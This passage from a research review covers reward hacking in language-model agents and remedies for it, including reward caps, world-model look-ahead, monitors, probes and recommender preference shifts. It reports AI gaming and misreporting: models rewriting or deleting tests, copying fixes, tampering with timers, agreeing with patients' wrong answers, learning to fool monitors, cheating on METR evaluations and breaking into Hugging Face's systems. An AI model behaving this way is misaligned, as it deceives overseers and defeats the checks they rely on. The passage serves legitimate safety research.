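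Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost more than a quarter of its correct programs. With accurate tests it kept improving from turn to turn, so revision alone does not explain the decline. GPT-5 went back and forth, breaking a correct program to satisfy a wrong test, then undoing the change when a correct test failed, which exposed it to a wrong test again.

The researchers counted a revision as a hack if the agent had just seen a wrong test that its old program failed, and its new program passed that test and all the correct public ones. They used GPT-5 to sort the hacks into types, after checking its labels on 50 examples and agreeing with 47. For most models, 40–70% of the hacks changed the problem that the program solved. In one task, the program must find the least a shopper can pay if he can steal one item for every second the cashier spends on another. In the wrong test, the cashier spends no time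 on any item, so the shopper should pay the full 111, but the expected output is 0. The agent deleted a check that had given the right answer, so the new program let the shopper leave without paying. Such edits are harder to spot than a line that returns 0 for one input.

Reinforcement learning increased the number of hacks Qwen3 8B produced from 229 to 855. The last stage of training was myopic, meaning it rewarded each revision only for its immediate result. This did not discourage trust in the feedback, because the feedback was accurate in training and trusting it earned reward within a single turn. The rise in hacks overstates the damage, since the loss of correct programs between the first attempt and turn 8 grew only from 4.0 to 5.5 percentage points.

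When the researchers added examples with wrong tests to the training data, the count fell to 85, and the share of the model's programs that were correct rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over the eight turns. On a separate benchmark with accurate tests, the share of correct programs fell slightly, from 38.0% to 37.4%. The researchers suggest that the model had become more reluctant to act on feedback.

As in the MONA coding task, the score already has a ceiling, so a cap would not help. The researchers had to make the training reward steeper near its maximum, whereas a saturating reward flattens there. When they rewarded the share of tests passed, models learned to keep writing partly correct programs. The researchers then gave 1 point for passing every test, 0.2 for passing at least half, 0 for passing some but fewer than half, and −0.1 for passing none.

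### Simulate, discard or defer

To look ahead, a language-model agent needs a world model that can predict text. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a text world model as a function that takes the current state and a candidate action and returns a description of the next state, such as a webpage, a terminal's output or a user's reply. Developers can train or prompt a language model to predict the next state directly, or have it write a simulator as ordinary code. The prediction can cover the whole next state or only what changes. Predicting only the changes suits webpages, where a click may alter a few elements on a page thousands of words long.

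*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) gives a simple procedure for using such predictions to avoid harm. Its motivating example is a coding agent that updates a database exactly as a user asked but silently removes a rule that other services depend on. Under the procedure, an agent does the following before each decision:

1. It lists candidate actions.
2. It simulates each one for a few steps, taking the action at the first step and doing nothing afterwards.
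3. It discards every candidate that leads to an unsafe predicted state at any step.
4. If any candidates remain, it takes the one that best serves its goal. Otherwise it defers, for instance to a person.

Madapathi tested the procedure on artificial systems of 10 or 20 variables, without a language model. Each variable's next value depends on a few of the others, plus some noise. An action sets one variable to a chosen value and is unsafe if it pushes a different variable over a threshold within three steps, so the planner has to trace indirect effects. The planner chose among six candidate actions in each of 300 episodes per system, and in a quarter of the episodes every candidate was unsafe.

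To compare systems of different difficulty, Madapathi scored each planner on a scale set by two references. An oracle that simulates the true system scores 0, and a planner that predicts no change scores 1. If the oracle breaks the safety rule in 10% of episodes and the no-change planner breaks it in 30%, a planner that scores 0.25 breaks it in 15%.

| World model | 10 variables | 20 variables | 10 variables, two set at once |
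|---|---|---|---|
| Separate mechanism for each variable | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Best of three standard networks | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

The best model had a small network for each variable and learned which other variables each variable depends on. Its lead was within the noise on 10-variable systems but clearer when an action set two variables at once, which never happened in training. The gains did not come from refusing to act, since the planner reached its goal in 73% of episodes on 10-variable systems, out of a possible 75%.

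Every planner fell well short of the oracle. Giving the best model the true dependencies between variables barely improved its score on the smaller systems, from 0.25 to 0.24, so most of the remaining error had other causes. Madapathi attributes this error to noise in the observations that the model learns from and uses to start each simulation.

Madapathi has withdrawn the claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, that the method reduced violations 36-fold compared with a standard network, from 18% to 0.5%. The original model had learned no dependencies between variables in any run, so it predicted the next state from the action alone. It did well because each action directly set either the safety variable or the goal variable during the test, which left no indirect effects to predict. The unsafe values also lay outside the range used in training. When Madapathi moved them inside that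 range, the standard network's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. A planner can therefore look much safer than other methods in a test that requires hardly any look-ahead.

The corrected study still favours the winning model, because the artificial systems are built the way that model assumes. The model's variables are also the ones the safety rule mentions. A version that first translated the observations into its own internal variables scored 0.68 and 0.90, worse than all the standard networks. In that version, an instruction to set the third variable changed the third internal variable, which did not necessarily represent the same thing. A language-model agent would face a similar problem, because someone has to extract the relevant variables from its tool calls before the safety rule can apply. Madapathi considers this the most important open step.

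### Offering language models a simulator

Madapathi's planner simulates every candidate because its code requires it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) instead let nine language models that can read images decide at each step whether to try an action in a simulator before taking it. The models had to cross a grid with holes, navigate rooms, direct a robot arm and push boxes onto targets. They also answered questions about pictures, with a video generator as the simulator.

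The table shows how often each model used the simulator at least once, and each model's average success on the agent tasks with and without simulator access.

| Model | Use in agent tasks | Use in picture questions | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 9.7% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 0.2% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.1% | 0.9% | 41% | 43% |
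| GPT-5 | 20.8% | 0.0% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 36.8% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.1% | 36.4% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.6% | 0.5% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53.2% | 0.6% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.1% | 1.2% | 37% | 33% |

The models rarely used the simulator for picture questions. In the agent tasks, their use varied enormously and had little to do with how much they needed it. The weakest model used it least, and the model that used it most had the largest drop in performance when given access. Only the two GPT-5 models did better on average with access. GPT-5 improved most on the grid with holes, where its success rate rose from 77% to 89%.

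In the agent tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so prediction errors cannot explain the poor results. The agents repeated actions, repeatedly revised their plans without making progress, or misread the simulation's results. GPT-4o sorted the failures into these types, so the explanations are less certain than the success rates. Success was lower in episodes with more calls to the simulator. That may partly be because agents call the simulator more often in harder episodes, but average success fell in all four tasks when Qian and colleagues required every agent to simulate before acting.

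Models also often simulated only the answer they already favoured. In the picture questions, a model that guessed wrong could request a simulation that assumed its guess was right, then treat the plausible result as confirmation. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several competing guesses and choosing the one that best fits what the agent can see. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and later ones may do better.

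### Choosing how far to look

Look-ahead helped the agent in *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). At each step, the agent first decides how many steps ahead to simulate, from none up to a fixed maximum. It then alternates between choosing an action and predicting the result, and reviews the imagined sequence for conflicts and dead ends before picking its real action. The researchers trained the world model that makes these predictions on text records of expert play and of an agent's own attempts.

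On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the method raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 19.3% to 41.4% without changing the agent's weights. The baseline was ReAct, a standard method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Most of the gain came from tasks that involve finding and moving objects. Success rose from 25.7% to 82.9% on tasks that required picking up one object and putting it somewhere, but stayed at 12.5% on tasks that required heating something.

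A second version learns how far to look. Expert records show which action to take but not how much foresight it needed, so Liu and colleagues label each step with the number k that maximises

log p(a* | s, imagined k steps) − λk,

where a* is the expert's action, s is the current state, p is the probability the agent gives to a* and λ is a charge per simulated step. Suppose the agent gives the expert's action a probability of 0.30 with no look-ahead, 0.60 after one imagined step and 0.65 after three. With λ at 0.1, the three options score −1.20, −0.61 and −0.73, so the label is one step. After learning from these labels, the agent practises with reinforcement learning, where the reward again includes a charge for each simulated step.

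This version solved 88.6% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 71.4% without the reinforcement learning and 82.1% for the best competing training method. It also did better than an agent that looked ahead a random number of steps, and with less computation. This suggests that it matters when an agent simulates, which fits Qian and colleagues' finding that an exact simulator helps little if the agent uses it badly. But the two studies used different tasks and models, so they do not show that a fixed procedure or training would have helped Qian and colleagues' agents.

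### How prediction errors grow, and how planners select them

Every simulated step starts from the previous prediction, so an error early in the sequence affects everything after it. Li and colleagues cite a study in which text world models predicted single steps in structured environments with about 99% accuracy. If each step has a 99% chance of being right when all the earlier steps were right, about 90% of ten-step simulations contain no errors, but only about 61% of fifty-step simulations do. With 90% accuracy per step, only about 35% of ten-step simulations contain no errors.

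Liu and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the facts in each predicted state with those in the real one. Accuracy fell with every additional step. The agent's success rate rose up to three simulated steps and then declined, while the computation needed for simulation kept growing. Beyond three steps, the harm from wrong predictions seems to have outweighed the benefit of simulating further ahead.

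A model that predicts one step accurately can still predict several steps poorly. In Madapathi's 10-variable systems, the model with its own internal variables predicted the next observation about as well as the standard networks. Over three steps after an action, its error was 0.032, compared with 0.013 for one of those networks and 0.009 for the best model. Li and colleagues report a similar pattern for web agents, where short descriptions of what changed worked well for choosing the next action but deteriorated fastest over longer plans.

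These errors would accumulate even if the agent simulated a single plan. When the agent chooses among several, it also tends to favour plans whose outcomes the model overestimates, and discarding unsafe candidates does not remove this bias. Suppose all the candidates are unsafe, and the model independently misjudges each one as safe with a probability of 5%. The chance that at least one passes is 26% with six candidates and 92% with fifty. If one passes, the agent acts when it should have deferred. Harmful shortcuts may also appear to serve the goal better than safe actions, in which case the agent will choose a shortcut misjudged as safe over a safe alternative.

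A safety margin reduces the risk. If the threshold is 1.0 and predictions have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, an action that truly brings the variable to 1.0 has an even chance of passing. If the agent accepts only actions with predicted values below 0.8, that chance falls to about 2%. However, the agent will also reject more safe actions and defer more often. Madapathi's planner had no margin and no estimate of its uncertainty, and the paper suggests adding both.

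A cap could help at the last stage, when the agent compares the candidates that passed the safety check. Suppose a safe action has a predicted value of 10, and a harmful shortcut that the model wrongly predicted to be safe has a predicted value of 40. If the agent caps values at 10, the two are tied, and it can choose the one whose predictions stay further from the safety threshold. The cap does not correct the safety prediction, so the agent could still choose the shortcut if the model is badly wrong about its effects. None of these studies tested a cap on predicted values.

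### Safety and success are not measures of reward hacking

These studies provide no direct evidence on whether run-time simulation makes language-model agents hack less. Only *COBALT* counts reward hacks, and its agents had no look-ahead. Madapathi measures violations of a safety rule that is correct by definition, so the planner has no faulty score to exploit. Qian et al. and Liu et al. measure task success, which would be a poor guide to reward hacking if the check for success were itself faulty.

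The coding loop shows why the answer would depend on what the simulator predicts. If it predicted the results of the public tests, the agent would favour the program that lets the shopper leave without paying, because that program passes the incorrect test. To reject that program, the agent would need a simulator that predicts how the program handles the problem as written, and would have to trust that prediction over a failed test.

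## Evidence from production training and systems in use

Developers who train coding agents often cap the reward unintentionally. After the agent edits a program, the training system runs a set of tests and gives a fixed reward if they all pass and nothing otherwise. The agent therefore can't get an unusually large reward by cheating, but it receives the same reward for making the tests pass without solving the problem as it does for solving it.

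### When the exploit earns the full reward

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Huawei that trains coding agents inside the software that normally runs them. Each attempt ends with a single reward of 0 or 1. The researchers saw agents take shortcuts that exposed information about the grading, and found faulty environments where the reward did not depend on what the agent did. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes similar training for the company's own models. Some agents looked up the published fix for a bug instead of working out a repair, and a copied fix earns the full reward.

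Lowering the fixed reward would not reduce how strongly training reinforces such exploits. Like the version of GRPO described earlier, Du and colleagues' system compares several attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one of 16 attempts is an exploit that passes the tests and the other 15 fail. The exploit's training signal is about 3.9 and each failure's is about −0.26. These signals would stay the same if passing earned 10 points or 0.1 points instead of 1, because the differences from the average and the standard deviation would change in the same proportion.

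The signal reinforcing the exploit is strongest when the exploit is rare. When 15 of the 16 attempts use it, the signal for each of those 15 is only 0.26. When all 16 use it, the signal is zero, so training stops reinforcing the exploit but doesn't remove it.

Some documented cases instead involve an open-ended score. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, which collects cases from earlier reasoning models, describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 had to make a calculation run faster on a graphics chip. Shorter running times earned higher scores, and the model tampered with the time measurement. Capping the credit for speed would limit the gain from tampering, but a model that controls the timer could still report a time that earns the maximum.

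### Three tasks with a known loophole

Controlled experiments can show more than reports of individual exploits. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on three tasks modelled on faults seen in real systems. Each task had a different reward, and they ran each method with ten random seeds.

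| Task | Reward for doing the task well | Reward for the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles | The same 3.5 points, for replacing the tests |
| Medical questions | 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer | 0.5 points for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion |
| Short biographies | Credit for the number of facts, the share that are true, and overall quality | A higher total, because added detail outweighs the loss of accuracy |

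On the standard coding problems, every unmonitored run learned to hack. The model also learned the exploit in the medical task, even though it earns only half the full reward there. Half of the patients' suggestions are correct, so a model that always agrees earns 1 point half the time and 0.5 points otherwise, an average of 0.75. A model that ignored the suggestions would have to be right about three-quarters of the time to do as well. Training can therefore favor an exploit even when honest success earns more, because honest success is less certain.

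A cap looks most useful in the biography task. A low cap on the reward for detail would reduce the gain from adding invented facts, although the model could still invent facts up to the cap.

Wong and colleagues tested monitors rather than caps. The monitors included a larger language model that judged each answer and a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the model being trained. When a monitor flagged an answer in the coding task, training subtracted a penalty from the reward. In most runs with this simple penalty, the model still learned to hack, partly because it learned to produce answers that the monitors misjudged. The models' coding ability changed little over training.

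Artificial monitors that made random errors worked better than real monitors that were equally or more accurate, because random errors have no pattern for a model to learn. Suppose such a monitor is right 90% of the time and the penalty is 3 points. A hack earns 3.5 points when the monitor misses it and 0.5 when the monitor catches it, for an average of 0.8. An honest model that solves 35% of the problems averages 1.55 points before penalties and 1.25 after penalties for false alarms. Honest work earns more in this case, but the hack would earn more if the model solved fewer than 20% of the problems.

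When the reward is fixed, developers can calculate how large a penalty must be to make a hack worth less on average than an honest failure. Ignoring false alarms, the penalty must exceed 3 points divided by the share of hacks that the monitor detects, which is 3.3 points at 90% detection and 10 points at 30%. But larger penalties also do more damage when the monitor is wrong. When the penalty rose with the monitor's score and had twice the usual weight, 40% of runs ended up producing only incorrect answers.

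Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. When the model could solve 49% of the training problems at the start instead of 20%, the share of runs that learned to hack fell from 100% to 60%, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. This may be partly because each attempt is scored relative to the others in its group. If one of 16 attempts uses an exploit and the other 15 fail, the exploit gets a training signal of 3.9. If eight of those 15 pass honestly, the exploit and each honest success get a signal of 0.9.

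For the other two tasks, Wong and colleagues combined easier problems with a lower threshold for flagging answers. They also used a stronger judge, or dropped the answers the probe flagged from training instead of penalising them. In the medical task, hacking fell to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and the judge achieved this without reducing performance. In the biography task, the stronger judge fully suppressed hacking, but the probe reduced it only slightly. Across all their experiments, they conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance.

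Perfect detection would prevent most of the hacking. In earlier runs on the same coding loophole, with three seeds per method, the researchers used a monitor that correctly identified every hack. Penalising the hacks reduced them from 79% of test answers to almost none. Dropping them from training left 0.9%, apparently because the model kept replacing the tests in answers that were also correct, which training still rewarded.

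Learning to hack can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. Wong and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a large model in the company's production coding environments. The model became misaligned beyond the coding exploits. Penalising known hacks and using prompts that presented hacking as acceptable during training both limited this spread. Such prompts leave the reward unchanged but change what the model learns from exploiting it. MacDiarmid and colleagues had primed their model to hack, so the study does not show how often a model would find the exploits unaided.

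### How cheating distorts a measurement

Reward hacking also makes a finished model's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate depended on how METR counted attempts in which the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a strategy the task did not allow.

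| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The comparison does not show what caused the cheating, because METR did not compare versions of the model trained with different rewards. METR says that prompts and the wording of tasks can also affect the rate.

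METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's undesirable behaviour, avoided training against the model's written reasoning, and monitored its internal use extensively. But METR could become more concerned if a later model showed much less of this behaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

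The same difficulty applies to incidents outside tests. Wong and colleagues mention a 2026 case in which agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in connection with a cybersecurity benchmark. They note that reward hacking is one suggested explanation. Investigators can examine what the agents did, but they cannot tell from one incident whether the same agents would have behaved differently with a capped reward or a better world model.

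### A query rewriter that wrote too much

*CoRe* (Wen, Sun et al., 2026) gives an unusually complete account of a reward hack in a commercial product. TikTok uses a language model to rewrite the searches people make just after watching a video. If someone watches a video about cars and then types "jaguar", the model might write "jaguar sports car review". The search engine uses the rewritten query alongside the original, so a bad rewrite or a model failure does limited damage.

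There is no correct rewrite to compare with, so the reward comes from the search engine's own relevance model, which scores how well a query matches a video. Let S_pos be the rewrite's average score on videos that users tended to click, S_neg its average on videos that they saw but tended to ignore, and S_rand its average on random videos. The original reward was

(S_pos^1.1 / S_neg) × (S_pos / S_rand)^0.05,

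with a floor of 0.05 and a ceiling of 20. Rewrites could be at most 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

During a pilot, the rewrites grew longer each week and more of them reached the length limit, while the reward kept improving. Wen and colleagues found that the model had learned to hedge by mentioning several things the user might mean. The relevance model gives slightly higher scores to queries that share more words with a video, and videos that users click tend to cover more meanings than those they ignore. Hedging therefore raised S_pos more than S_neg.

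The length limit also hid part of the problem. The reward was based on the first 30 tokens, because the search engine would use only those, so a rewrite that stopped naturally at that point could receive the same reward as one that would have gone on much longer. The limit kept long rewrites out of the search engine but did not penalize the model for generating them.

The reward ceiling of 20 did not help, because average rewards were only a little above 1. A lower ceiling might not have helped much either. The training method samples 30 rewrites for each search and trains the model to prefer the two with the highest rewards to the two with the lowest. A cap affects this comparison only if it makes the rewards equal or too close for the system to use the pair.

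Wen and colleagues instead added two penalties, one for each cause. They multiplied the reward by (25/L)^0.05 for rewrites with a length L above 25 tokens, and by 0.98 for rewrites that the limit had cut off. A rewrite cut off at 30 tokens loses about 0.9% of its reward to the length penalty and about 2.9% to both combined. To test the penalties, they trained one model with them and one without on the same week of data, then evaluated both on the following week.

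| Measure | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share of rewrites cut off by the limit | 82% | 38% |
| S_pos | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| S_pos divided by S_rand | 11.38 | 11.83 |
| Full reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |

The penalties clearly reduced the length. The increase in the full reward is weaker evidence that the rewrites improved, because Wen and colleagues include the penalties in that reward. Cutting off fewer rewrites would alone raise it by about 1.3%, roughly the whole increase. The other two scores exclude the penalties and also rose, but they come from the relevance model that the hedging had exploited.

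The penalties are small, which may explain why the limit still cut off 38% of rewrites. A rewrite at the limit gains more from hedging than it loses if hedging raises S_pos by more than about 2.6% and leaves the other scores unchanged. Wen and colleagues deliberately made the penalties mild, expecting them to matter when a model's whole output drifted towards long rewrites.

TikTok retrains the model every week and replaces the current version only if three reward measures improve and four other measures, including average length and the share of rewrites cut off, stay within set ranges. Over five months, 16 of 20 candidates passed. Three of the four rejected candidates would have passed a check of the reward measures alone.

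In tests on live traffic, people changed their searches less often when the rewriter was in use. The tests compared successive versions of the whole search system, so they show that the rewriter was useful but not how much the penalties contributed.

### Recommenders and the people who use them

The rewriter influences which videos people see and click, and those clicks supply the next week's training data. In the advertising loop described earlier, this kind of feedback reinforced an advert's popularity. A recommender that chooses what people see every day may also change what they like.

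*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll and colleagues, 2022) argues that a recommender trained for long-term results has a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. Capping the reward for each click would not remove this incentive. Suppose a user clicks on 5% of recommendations, but would click on 8% after a month of videos that narrowed their interests. The recommender's total reward would rise even though each click earned the same modest amount.

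A total cap of 5 clicks per 100 recommendations would remove that gain, but it would remove the incentive to earn more clicks by making better recommendations. The designer would also have to know how often each user would have clicked without the influence.

Carroll and colleagues propose a form of look-ahead that takes place before designers release a recommender:

1. They train a model of users on records of past interactions, from which it learns how preferences change.
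2. They use the model to predict how preferences would shift under a new recommender.
3. They compare the predicted shifts with a set of shifts they consider safe, such as those that would occur without the recommender's influence.
4. They can then train the recommender with a penalty for shifts outside that set.

The penalty resembles a penalty for departing from a base policy, but it applies to changes in people instead of changes in the system's behaviour. Carroll and colleagues tested the approach in simulation, where their model effectively estimated users' preferences and how users would respond to new recommenders. These experiments do not show whether the predictions would be accurate for real users, or whether the penalty would prevent harmful shifts among them.

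*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) objects to Carroll and colleagues' choice of safe shifts, because they treat a shift in preferences as natural if it would occur under random recommendations. Someone who discovers classical music through a recommender may be glad of the change, even though random videos would not have produced it. To separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones, a system would have to learn which preferences people want to have.

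The same paper makes this objection to two other remedies. Everitt and colleagues suggested serving each user according to the preferences they would have had without using the system. Farquhar and colleagues suggested preventing the algorithm from using a change in the user's preferences as a means to its goal. Both remedies remove an incentive to manipulate people, but neither accounts for whether the person would welcome a particular change.

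*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) warns that preferences are so complex and noisy that it can be impossible to predict exactly how a recommender will influence its users. It still argues that estimating and penalising preference shifts is better than leaving them unmeasured. The paper also discusses operators who deliberately manipulate users for financial or political reasons. Neither a reward cap nor look-ahead would protect users in that case, because the operator chooses both the reward and which shifts count as safe.

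### What developers do today

Developers of coding agents mostly try to remove exploits and detect the ones they miss. Before training its MiMo-V2.6 models, Xiaomi deleted files that could reveal the solution to a task and restricted network access. It then used an agent to search the training environments for remaining exploits. The agent found many that Xiaomi had not seen in training, and the company repeated both steps until the agent could find no more.

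During training, Xiaomi audited the agents' work and used a grading model that set the reward to zero when it confirmed a hack. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final training of both models. We can't tell from this figure how much hacking these measures prevented without a comparison run that didn't use them. The figure also excludes hacks the grader failed to confirm.

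Xiaomi ran a comparison for another part of the grader's work. Under a pass-or-fail reward, a careless program that passes gets the same reward as a careful one. The grader ranks the passing programs and shifts training signal towards the better ones, keeping the total the same. If two passing programs each have a training signal of 0.5 and the grader weights the second program half as much as the first, their signals become about 0.67 and 0.33.

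Models trained without this grading increasingly used workarounds, such as hiding errors and relaxing checks, to pass the tests. Models trained with it tended to make smaller, more precise changes. The maximum reward before grading was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from distinguishing between programs that had earned that maximum.

Du and colleagues use similar defences. Their system applies network access controls that the agent cannot change and hides the repository's history while the agent works. Wong and colleagues recommend stronger judges, more sensitive monitors, probes trained on the specific task, and easier training problems. They also advise developers to choose monitors for their resistance to adaptation, not just their accuracy, and to drop answers that probes flag instead of penalising them. Their recommendations include neither reward caps nor look-ahead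 by the agent.

These systems use caps mainly to keep training stable. Xiaomi limits how much its grader can amplify the signal for a good program, and caps the deduction for a long answer. Wen and colleagues clip their reward and cite Preference as Reward, the saturating reward described earlier, as related work on the shape of rewards. Neither team tested its caps as a defence against reward hacking.

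Look-ahead is even less common. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes MONA as a promising step towards training objectives that resist reward hacking. Xiaomi's search for exploits before training is also a kind of look-ahead, but the developers use the predictions to repair the environment, and the agent they then train does not use them to judge its own actions. Of the items on the 2016 list, current practice is closest to careful engineering and the search for false high scores.
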